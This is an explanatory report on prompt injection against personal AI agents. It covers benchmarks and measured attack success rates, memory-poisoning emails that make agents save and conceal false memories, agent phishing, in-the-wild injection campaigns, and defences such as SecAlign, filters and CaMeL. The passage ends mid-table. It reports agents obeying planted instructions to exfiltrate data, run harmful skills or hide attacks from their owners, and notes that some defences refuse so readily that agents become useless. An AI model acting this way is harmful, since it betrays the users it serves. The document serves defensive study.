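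Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) lists what Muse needs to work as Meta intends, including the user's inbox, calendar, payment card and smart home accounts. Meta says it keeps Muse data out of its advertising systems and lets users opt out of training. The data is available for training until the user finds the opt-out setting, and many people never look for one.

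OpenAI has made a narrower promise about one feature, a plugin released in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search the user's text messages, summarise threads, and draft and send replies. Fortune (2026) reports that the plugin needs Full Disk Access and two other powerful permissions, and that OpenAI says ChatGPT builds no index of the messages and doesn't start reading them just because the plugin is on. This limits over-collection and is a better design than copying the whole archive in advance. But when the user asks about messages and ChatGPT reads them, what happens to them afterwards depends more on the rules for storing and training on ChatGPT conversations than on the absence of an index. Some OpenAI customers use a Zero Data Retention arrangement, which shows that a provider can run an agent without keeping its text.

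The companies make these statements about themselves, and users have no practical way to check them. The statements are also addressed only to the user, not to the other people in the conversation. An interviewee told Fortune that if he turned the plugin on, the people he writes to would never be notified. The Jerusalem Post makes the same complaint about consent, though it concedes that people have pasted other people's texts into ChatGPT for years. But a person who pastes a text chooses which message to share, while an agent with Full Disk Access can search years of messages. Anna can opt out of training on her own account, but the other families in the parents' group have no such setting.

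## How often do attacks succeed, in tests and in use?

Researchers can measure deliberate attacks more easily than an agent's own mistakes, because they plant the attacks themselves and know what each one is meant to do. They report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Published rates range from 0% to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how teams built their tests.

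### How a test is built

Many later studies reuse the design of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). One of its four simulated environments is an office account with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, all filled with made-up data. The agent gets a user task, such as counting the day's appointments. The attacker has a separate goal, such as having the agent send a security code from the inbox to an outside address. The researchers put the attacker's text in a place where a stranger could plausibly write and that the agent has to read to finish the user's task.

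After the run, two short programs inspect the simulated accounts and the agent's answer. One checks whether the agent finished the user's task, and the other checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

They paired each user task with each attacker's goal in the same environment, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo now has over 900. It produces three scores:

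- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is met.

The attack rate means little without the other two measures, because an agent that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. A model can also look safe because it lacks the skill to carry out an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it.

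The best models at the time completed less than 66% of the user tasks with no attack present. Against GPT-4o, the most effective version of the main attack succeeded 47.7% of the time on average. In the environment built around the chat service Slack, 92% of attacks worked, perhaps because the attacker could write much of what the agent read there. One attack in the travel environment never worked. It required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one of the two.

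These figures are now out of date. GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all the instruction injections that Choi and colleagues ran in AgentDojo, but it did much worse when they injected false data instead.

### OpenClaw with older models

AgentDojo's agent and accounts are simulations. In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked the real OpenClaw program in an isolated test environment with planted secrets. Their benchmark is the Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB).

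One test used as targets 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that could do harm if misused, such as skills for sending email, transferring money or exporting contacts. Each time, the user asked for something unrelated to the target skill, and the first tool's result contained the attacker's text. The attack counted as a success if the agent then called the target skill.

With no added defence, the plainest attack wording succeeded in 34.2–46.0% of trials, depending on the model, and a combination of several techniques succeeded in 52.7–66.8%. Protective text around the prompt cut the range for all attacks to 10.5–22.0%. The agent called some tool in at least 93.8% of trials in every setting, so the attacks mostly changed which tool it used, and checking only that the agent was still working would not have revealed them.

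Another 160 cases concerned memory. Attackers extracted a marked item from long-term memory in 54.0–62.5% of trials and changed one in 60.4–71.5%. The rates for short-term memory were lower. In the tests that changed memory, the attacker's instructions went directly into the agent's prompt, so the rates for changing memory apply to someone who can message the agent, not to a stranger whose email it reads.

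The main weakness of PASB is its choice of models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024. The results are weak evidence of how OpenClaw would behave with a current commercial model. They may be more relevant to people who run a small open model at home, though Qwen, the smallest of the three, had the lowest rates. The percentages are averages over repeated trials, but Wang, Xu and colleagues don't give the number of repeats. A call to a dangerous skill also doesn't by itself mean that data was lost.

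### Add-on files

An agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill its owner has installed, so a malicious line there is hard to recognise. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 skills and 202 pairings of an injection with a user task. The tests ran in the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, using models from about 2025.

In 76 of the pairings, the planted instruction was one no agent should ever follow, such as deleting all the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. For these they also measured what an attacker gains from placing the same instruction at five different points in the skill file:

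| Model | Success in a single run | Success at one or more of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Size doesn't explain the order, since Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models and resisted best. The rates in the right-hand column are lower than they would be if attempts were independent. Five independent attempts with a 42.7% chance each would succeed at least once about 94% of the time, and five with a 15.9% chance about 58% of the time. This comparison is rough because the columns use different sets of injections and different judges. Still, it suggests that a model that resists an instruction in one position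 will usually resist it in others, and that an attacker would gain more from changing the attack than from repeating it.

The other 126 pairings used instructions that could be innocent. For example, a skill for making presentations might tell the agent to back up every edited file to a central server, which is sensible if the server belongs to the user's employer but theft if it belongs to the skill's author. Without a rule about such instructions, agents carried them out in 41.0% of cases with Haiku 4.5 and up to 79.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. It is debatable how many of these were failures, but the cases where a rule identified the action as a violation are clearer. Across three models, such a rule reduced the average from 46.8% to 26.1%.

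Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a separate script. For ambiguous instructions, the success rate was 71.8% when it was in a script and 53.8% when it wasn't. For plainly harmful instructions, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. In many cases the model ran the script without reading it first.

Schmotz and colleagues point out that their attacks are simple, and that an injection tailored to one model and task might succeed much more often. They count 76 plainly harmful pairings when describing the benchmark but 82 when reporting single-run results. Differences of a few points between models shouldn't carry much weight.

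### One email and a false memory

The planted notes that Pulipaka and colleagues studied could come from any document. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limited the attacker to one email, with no chance to see the agent's reaction and try again. They sent it through a real mail server to an inbox that also held ordinary messages.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, its reply to the user did not reveal the attack, and the memory influenced what the agent did in a later session. The researchers trained a model to write the emails, using their own imitation of a personal agent, then tested it on 56 cases not used in training. Its attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of seven other attack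 methods consistently did as well.

The OpenClaw figure comes from only 56 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 76% to 94%. The test assumes that the victim doesn't read the agent's memory files or its record of tool calls, which seems fair for most home users. The attacker in the test trained a model for the purpose, which takes skill and money, so the result is better evidence of what a capable attacker could do than of what a typical spammer can do now.

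### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank these figures and conclude that memory is the weakest point of a personal agent.

| Test | Agent | What counts as success | Rate without added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Simulated, with GPT-4o | The simulated accounts end up as the attacker wanted | 47.7% |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | OpenClaw, three models from 2024 | The agent calls the target skill | 34.2–66.8% |
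| Schmotz and colleagues, plainly harmful cases | Three coding agents, eight models | The agent carries out the planted instruction | 8.5–68.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | The agent saves a false memory, hides it and later uses it | 87.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report the highest success rate despite using the strictest definition of success, largely because their attack was the strongest. The choice of attack can affect the success rate more than the choice of model. When Pulipaka and colleagues hid their target memory in an invented user review, GPT-5.5 saved 4.2% of the memories about preferences or behaviour. When they used an automated search to find better wording, it saved 99.8%. The first test alone would have made GPT-5.5 look very safe. In AgentDojo, an attack that addressed the user by the wrong name worked about half as often as one that used no name.

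How often attacks succeed also depends on where the model reads the attack text. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through AgentDojo's four environments, placing identical attack text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Moving the text from the output to the description raised the attack success rate from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

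The two conditions ranked 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%) in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so knowing which of two models was safer by one route was almost no help in predicting which was safer by the other. For most models, though, testing only the tool's output missed little risk. The median gap between the attack success rate in that test and the higher of the two rates was 1.4 percentage points, and a few models with very large gaps raised the mean to 9.1.

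Two tests of the same model can give very different results. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with planted notes meant to change how the agent used its tools, the attacks succeeded from start to finish about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on the same model succeeded 71.4% of the time, but they planted false facts and preferences, which Claude also saved much more readily in the Pulipaka study. The software around the model also differed between the two studies.

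Published benchmarks probably also tend to understate how often attacks succeed. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to improve the attack, while most benchmarks and defences relied on handwritten text. They also found that benchmarks mostly leave out tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file. A defence that ignores such content therefore looks better in those benchmarks than it would on someone's laptop.

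Comparisons within a single test are safer. They can show whether a software change helped, or whether one model resisted the tested attack better than another when it arrived by the tested route.

### Phishing an agent

An attacker may need only an ordinary-looking email that asks for something. In what Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) calls agent phishing, the agent complies with such an email without verifying the sender. The email contains no injected commands and doesn't pretend to come from the agent's owner or its software.

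Varonis, a data security company, built an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy and connected it to a Gmail inbox of invented business mail, including fake passwords and customer records. The company ran four simulations, comparing two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of standing instructions. The "generic" set covered only productivity, while the "strict" set also told the agent to beware of phishing and verify senders before acting.

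| What arrived | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A request for server logins from "Dan", the team lead, during a supposed emergency | Sent the logins | Sent the logins |
| A casual request for this week's customer list | Sent the list of 247 customers | Sent the list |
| A gift card offer linking to a fake site | Opened the site and entered invented details, then recognised the fraud | Refused at once |
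| A request to connect a malicious timesheet app through a real Google login | Investigated the app and stopped | Investigated the app and stopped |

Dan's email came from an outside Gmail account, so the agent could have caught the fraud by checking the address. It did something much harder with the timesheet app, where it traced the site the login would lead to and judged it suspicious. Varonis concludes that agents are already better than many people at spotting technical tricks but lack a colleague's sense of when a request is odd. The four results fit that conclusion, though four scenarios are little evidence for a general rule.

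Varonis doesn't say how many runs produced each result, so the table can't be used to calculate success rates. Varonis also relies partly on Pinchy's own account of the first failure, which is weaker evidence than the observed result that both kinds of request succeeded even though the agent's instructions included a written rule to verify senders.

Varonis admits that agent phishing is not clearly distinct from prompt injection, because any request is an implicit instruction. Under a broad definition, Dan's email is a prompt injection. The distinction matters for defence because software that searches incoming text for planted commands would find little to flag in a polite request for a customer list, and the same request would be fine if Dan had really sent it.

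### Evidence from outside the laboratory

A success rate measures how often attacks work once they reach an agent. The number of people harmed also depends on how many attacks agents encounter. If an agent reads *N* emails, pages and files in a year, a share *q* of them contain an attack suited to that agent, and a share *s* of those attacks succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is *Nqs*. Suppose an agent reads 100 items a day and *s* is 50%. If one item in a million is hostile, its owner can expect a successful attack about once every 55 years. If one in 100,000 is hostile, that becomes about once every five and a half years. These inputs are invented, but they show that *q* matters as much as *s*, and nobody has a good estimate of *q*. When an attacker targets a particular person, *q* depends on how many attacks the attacker chooses to send.

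The public evidence is plentiful for demonstrations and thin for theft.

Most known attacks on personal agents are researchers' demonstrations, including the email that got a private key out of OpenClaw and the file uploads from Claude Cowork. They prove that an attack works on a real product, but the victims were testers or consenting owners.

**OpenClaw fixed several flaws before any known abuse.** One involved instructions hidden in shared contacts, and the public reports describe Imperva's test and the repair but no victims. The Hacker News describes five more, in the extensions that connect OpenClaw to Slack, Discord, Microsoft Teams and two other chat services. The extensions checked some senders by display name instead of a fixed identifier, so a stranger who took a permitted person's name could get onto the list of permitted senders and steer the agent. Abuse of these flaws could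 still have gone unnoticed if nobody looked for it.

**Hostile text on live pages.** Google (2026) looked for real attempts by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for injections aimed at AI systems that browse the web. The archive adds 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Many of the first hits were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote injections to explain them.

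Google found pages with commands meant to delete every file on the visitor's computer, but thought they were unlikely to work. Most of what it found appeared to be pranks and experiments by individual site owners, much cruder than the attacks in recent research. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the total would roughly triple in a year, but the size of the threat is unclear without the underlying count.

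Some of the text has a clearer criminal purpose. In March 2026 Unit 42 reported its first sighting of a page written to get past an advertising platform's AI reviewer, which is not a personal agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that did target agents. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both had manipulated search rankings so that an agent looking for information would be more likely to land on them, and almost every personal agent can search the web.

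Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed criminal forums now advertise software that produces emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for agents. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar version is the most worrying for ordinary users because some calendars add invitations automatically, so an agent may read one that its owner never accepted.

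Advertising a product doesn't prove that it works, and Proofpoint doubts that agents would act on the text in one of the sample PDFs, given where the seller had put it. It calls the methods experimental and thinks most criminals have had little reason to switch to them while deceiving people is still so profitable. If the tools became reliable, a low price would give criminals a reason to switch, since buyers wouldn't need the skills that Zhang and colleagues had.

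ClawHavoc is the clearest criminal campaign against owners of personal agents, but its fake skills relied on conventional malware. There is much less evidence of criminals using text alone to make someone's agent hand over private data. In mid-2026, Proofpoint wrote that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation rather than observed attacks.

### What under-reporting could hide

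Few thefts have been confirmed, but others may have gone unnoticed, because an agent can leak data and still finish its owner's task. If the attacker took a password, the first visible sign may be a strange login weeks later, and the owner is likely to blame a data breach or a reused password. If an email planted false information or instructions in the agent's memory, the email may be long gone by the time the agent misbehaves.

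The searches also cover the easiest places to look. Google's study left out social media, and a scan of public pages misses pages that a site shows only to agents. It also misses private email, the most direct way to reach a chosen person's agent. Businesses sometimes have staff who investigate attacks and legal duties to report them, but a family with an agent on its laptop has neither.

There are also pressures to overstate the threat. Varonis, Proofpoint, Unit 42 and Zscaler are all in the business of selling protection, and a frightening report is good publicity. A count of hostile pages can rise quickly without any victims. Proofpoint's admission that most reporting isn't about real attacks is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

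To confirm a theft, an investigator has to connect the missing data to the text that made the agent send it, and the record of a tool call doesn't show that connection.

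## Can a model be trained, or a filter built, to ignore injected instructions?

Agent makers train the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source, and they add filters that inspect what the agent reads or is about to do. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither rules them out. The protection they give an owner therefore depends on how often an attacker can try and how much damage one successful attack can do.

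### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024 OpenAI researchers published a method called the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions from the system's operator above those from the user, and the user's above any in tool results. They trained a model on conversations in which instructions conflicted and the correct answer followed the higher-ranked one. For an agent summarising the morning's mail, a training example might contain the user's request, an email asking for a bank statement, and a reply that summarises the mail without sending anything.

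The training also has to include lower-ranked requests that the model should follow, such as the steps of an installation guide.

A model can rank text only if it can tell where the text came from, and attackers can imitate the labels that show this. StruQ, a defence that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024, removes the imitations before the model sees them. The developer reserves a few tokens for the agent's program, which uses them to mark where the user's instruction ends and the data begins. The program deletes any copies from the data, so an email can't contain a real marker. The researchers then trained the model on examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data, where the correct answer followed only the user's instruction.

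This is close to the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection, because the attacker can't forge the boundary. But the model has learned to respect the boundary only from examples, so an email that sounds like the user may still mislead it, as Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest.

StruQ shows the model only good answers. SecAlign, which researchers at Berkeley and Meta published later in 2024, also shows it bad ones. Each example has an input *x* that contains an injection, a preferred answer *y*⁺ that does the user's task, and a rejected answer *y*⁻ that obeys the attacker. Training tries to minimise

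*L* = −log σ(*β* [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]).

Here π gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ gives it under a frozen copy of the original. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so *L* is log 2, or about 0.69. With *β* at 0.1, *L* falls to about 0.55 if training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. Making the attacker's answer less likely therefore lowers *L*, as does making the right one more likely.

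Meta SecAlign (2025) applied this method to Meta's Llama models, and Meta released the trained models for download. They take untrusted data in a role separate from those of the system and the user. Someone who runs one of these models at home benefits only if their agent program puts emails and web pages in that role.

A fixed set of training examples goes out of date as attackers find new wording, so the large developers now generate attacks themselves. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes testing Gemini against attackers that adapt and using the results to harden it. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained its attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

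None of this training does much about false data, because a forged sender's address contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

### Filters and their two kinds of error

A filter is a separate check on the agent, usually by a second model. An incoming filter reads each email, page or tool result before the agent's model acts on it, and looks for planted instructions. An outgoing filter checks each tool call the agent proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes both. Many of Anthropic's products have incoming filters, and auto mode, now the default setting in Claude Code, adds an outgoing one. In the mail example, the incoming filter could catch the hostile paragraph when the agent opened the emails. If it didn't, the outgoing filter could still block the message with the bank statement.

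A stricter filter misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can add up to a big problem.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. The agent reads 100 items a day, and one item in 100,000 is hostile. Over 1,000 days, the filter will raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch about one attack. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each attack. If the program asks the owner about every alarm, the owner will soon click "allow" out of habit. If it drops flagged items without telling the owner, then at the 1% rate the owner will miss about one harmless item a day.

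OpenAI thinks filters on incoming text usually miss the best attacks. Its example is an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which was written like a routine work email and succeeded in half of tests with one particular user request. Recognising such an email is similar to detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it. For instance, it may have no information about whether the meeting mentioned in the email took place.

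An outgoing filter can use more information, because it can compare the proposed action with the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of their mail, emailing a bank statement would be out of place. But if the user asked the agent to pay an invoice, the filter may approve a payment to a false account number, because making a payment matches the request.

Filters and other defences also make agents slower or less useful. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Those that worked on the text used little computing but failed against sophisticated attacks. Those that controlled the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but some used up to three times as much computing as an undefended agent, and others refused so readily that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

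### What the developers report

Anthropic's September 2026 results for Fable 5.1 vary widely from test to test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, ran the first test in this table and supplied the automated attacker for the next two.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without injection filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of known attacks, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not tested |
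| The same benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% of attempts |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% of attempts |
| Browsing in Claude Cowork | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts | 0%, in auto mode |

The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they tended to work on more than one model. The coding test is much harsher because its attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 tries at each. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and risk detection with each try.

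The coding test also shows how much the attacker's strength matters. In the same 40 scenarios, an earlier version of the attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5, while the stronger version succeeded in 90.93%. Defences that looked strong on fixed tests have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt.

In the harsher coding test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a separate filter to stop people using Fable 5.1 for hacking, and when it flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted the attack in all of them, which is encouraging, although these attacks may have been milder, since the filter hadn't flagged them. Users are still exposed to whichever model answers, so the filter against hacking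 made prompt injection more likely to succeed. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

The 0% for browsing is weak evidence about an attacker who sets out to beat auto mode, because Anthropic developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them. Opus 5 had scored zero on an earlier set of 129 browser scenarios with filters on, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article puts attackers' success rate against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark at 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September the figure was 4.8%, but the model itself may not have changed, because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and had begun including answers from fallback models.

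OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, which it updated on 3 August, come from its own test environments. TechRepublic reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against the version called Sol. Indirect attacks, the main concern for a personal agent, succeeded more often, in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

Sol's 3.77% and Fable 5.1's 0.1% come from different attacks and tasks, so we can't conclude from them that Fable is nearly forty times safer. Developers also don't always report the same kind of score. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's document for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connected apps and gave a robustness score, where higher is better.

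The Gray Swan benchmark allows a rough comparison with Google. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, the lowest rate for any model outside the Claude family. Most other non-Claude models were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The conditions weren't quite equal, because it tested the Claude models without injection filters, while the public versions of other companies' models may have had them. Google emphasises using several layers of defence. It says training on adversarial data significantly improved Gemini 2.5's resistance, and it also uses models that detect malicious instructions and safeguards in the surrounding system.

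All three companies have released newer models since these tests. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. Claude Haiku 5.5 is cheaper, which makes it attractive for sorting mail all day. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's top models against adaptive attackers, but resisted less well than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the screen.

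### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A low success rate gives less protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, the same formula that applies to accidental disclosures over many tasks.

With *s* at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Reducing *s* to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it to 63% again. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, and Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

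Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. It is too high when attempts tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, an attack always works on 1% of set-ups and never on the rest. The average success rate is then 1%, but repeating the attack 100 times on one randomly chosen set-up still gives only a 1% chance of success.

Some of the developers' results don't fit the assumption that attack attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In the computer-use test, all five successful attacks on Opus 5 when it reasoned before acting were in the same scenario. Under that assumption, about four of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success across the 2,800 attempts. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the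 time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time. With independent attempts at 17.8%, ten would have been enough to reach 86%.

The formula underestimates the risk when the attacker learns from failure. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, the second 2%, the third 3% and so on. After 20 attempts, the attacker has about a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 18% if every attempt had stayed at 1%. The defender can learn too, by blocking the sender or retraining the filter after the first few attempts, which lowers the chance again.

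Combining defences calls for the same caution. If a model resists 99% of attacks and a filter catches 99%, only one attack in 10,000 gets through, provided that the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's. In the harsher coding test, incoming filters cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, so they let through about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. At that rate, they should have cut the figure for Claude Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to about 4%, but it fell only to 15.76%. Attacks good enough to work against Sonnet 5 may also be the kind that the filters miss.

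### Is 99% a failing grade?

Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, uses this arithmetic to argue against relying on such defences at all. He writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for whatever gets through, however obscure. Stopping 99% is excellent for a spam filter, since the spam it misses does little harm, but an attacker can try a hundred injections and may need only one to work.

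Willison was responding to a post by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, about the company's Atlas browser. Stuckey listed several defences, including systems that detect and quickly block attack campaigns, and training that rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions. He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Willison liked the rapid blocking, because OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users and shorten the time each one works. That doesn't help the people a new attack reaches first. He worried that talk of several layers of defence would make users feel safer than they are.

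In a post from March 2026, OpenAI accepts that some attacks will succeed and compares the agent to a customer service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will fool the employee with lies, so the employer caps the refunds the employee can give and has other systems flag suspicious messages, rather than looking for an employee nobody can fool. OpenAI wants agents to work the same way, so that a successful attack can't silently send out private data or take a dangerous action. Its check on links is one such safeguard. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail before this point because the model refuses, but that count excludes attacks nobody noticed.

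Both are right, but about different owners. In the filter example, cutting the attack success rate from 50% to 1% would lengthen the expected wait for a successful attack from five and a half years to about 270. Stopping 99% of attacks is therefore very good protection for someone no one is targeting. Willison's standard is the right one for a journalist or a company's finance director, whose enemies will send as many emails as it takes.

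The comparison with an employee also has limits. Willison points out that an AI system can't be held accountable, whereas a friend who misused his logged-in browser would face social consequences. Employees also differ from each other, so a lie that works on one may fail on the next, while millions of people may use the same model and be exposed to the same weaknesses.

Google's position is close to OpenAI's. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and then moves on from. If so, limits on what an agent can do matter more than the model's judgement, and they are harder to set for a personal agent than for a refund desk. A shop knows what a refund costs, whereas an agent that has read five years of someone's messages can do most of its damage in a single email, unless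 something other than the model controls where that email can go.

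## Can an agent be built so that injected text cannot steer it?

Developers can build an agent in which a stranger's text cannot add an action to the user's task, even if it completely fools a model. To do this, they have ordinary code decide what each model can read and which tool calls run. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

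This protection limits what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on today's kind of language model, so they look for narrower agents that can. An attacker can also still feed the agent false information.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. A controller, ordinary software, runs the tools and passes results around.

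Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. The controller does so and returns only a confirmation that VAR1 exists. The privileged model then has the quarantined model summarise VAR1, and the controller stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display VAR2, without having received any of the email's text.

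In the bank statement theft described earlier, a single model read the hostile paragraph and then requested a mailbox search. In Willison's design, the model that reads the paragraph can't call any tools, so the attacker can only corrupt its summary. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer only if it is a choice from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "newsletter", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

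Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. A summary altered by injected text can also trick the user, for example into pasting scrambled text, which contains their private data, into a website.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap. Suppose Anna asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The agent then follows the steps Anna wanted but sends her document to the attacker.

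### CaMeL, line by line

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) proposes a solution called CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"). It extends Willison's design, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program step by step. It attaches labels to every value and carries them over to anything derived from that value. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, a coded rule that allows or denies the call.

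*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of label. *Sources* record where a value came from, and *readers* record who may read it.

The DeepMind researchers used the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the notes. This table gives plausible labels, assuming that Anna's whole project team can read and edit the notes and that Anna has already given Bob access to the document.

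| Line of the program | Value it produces | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
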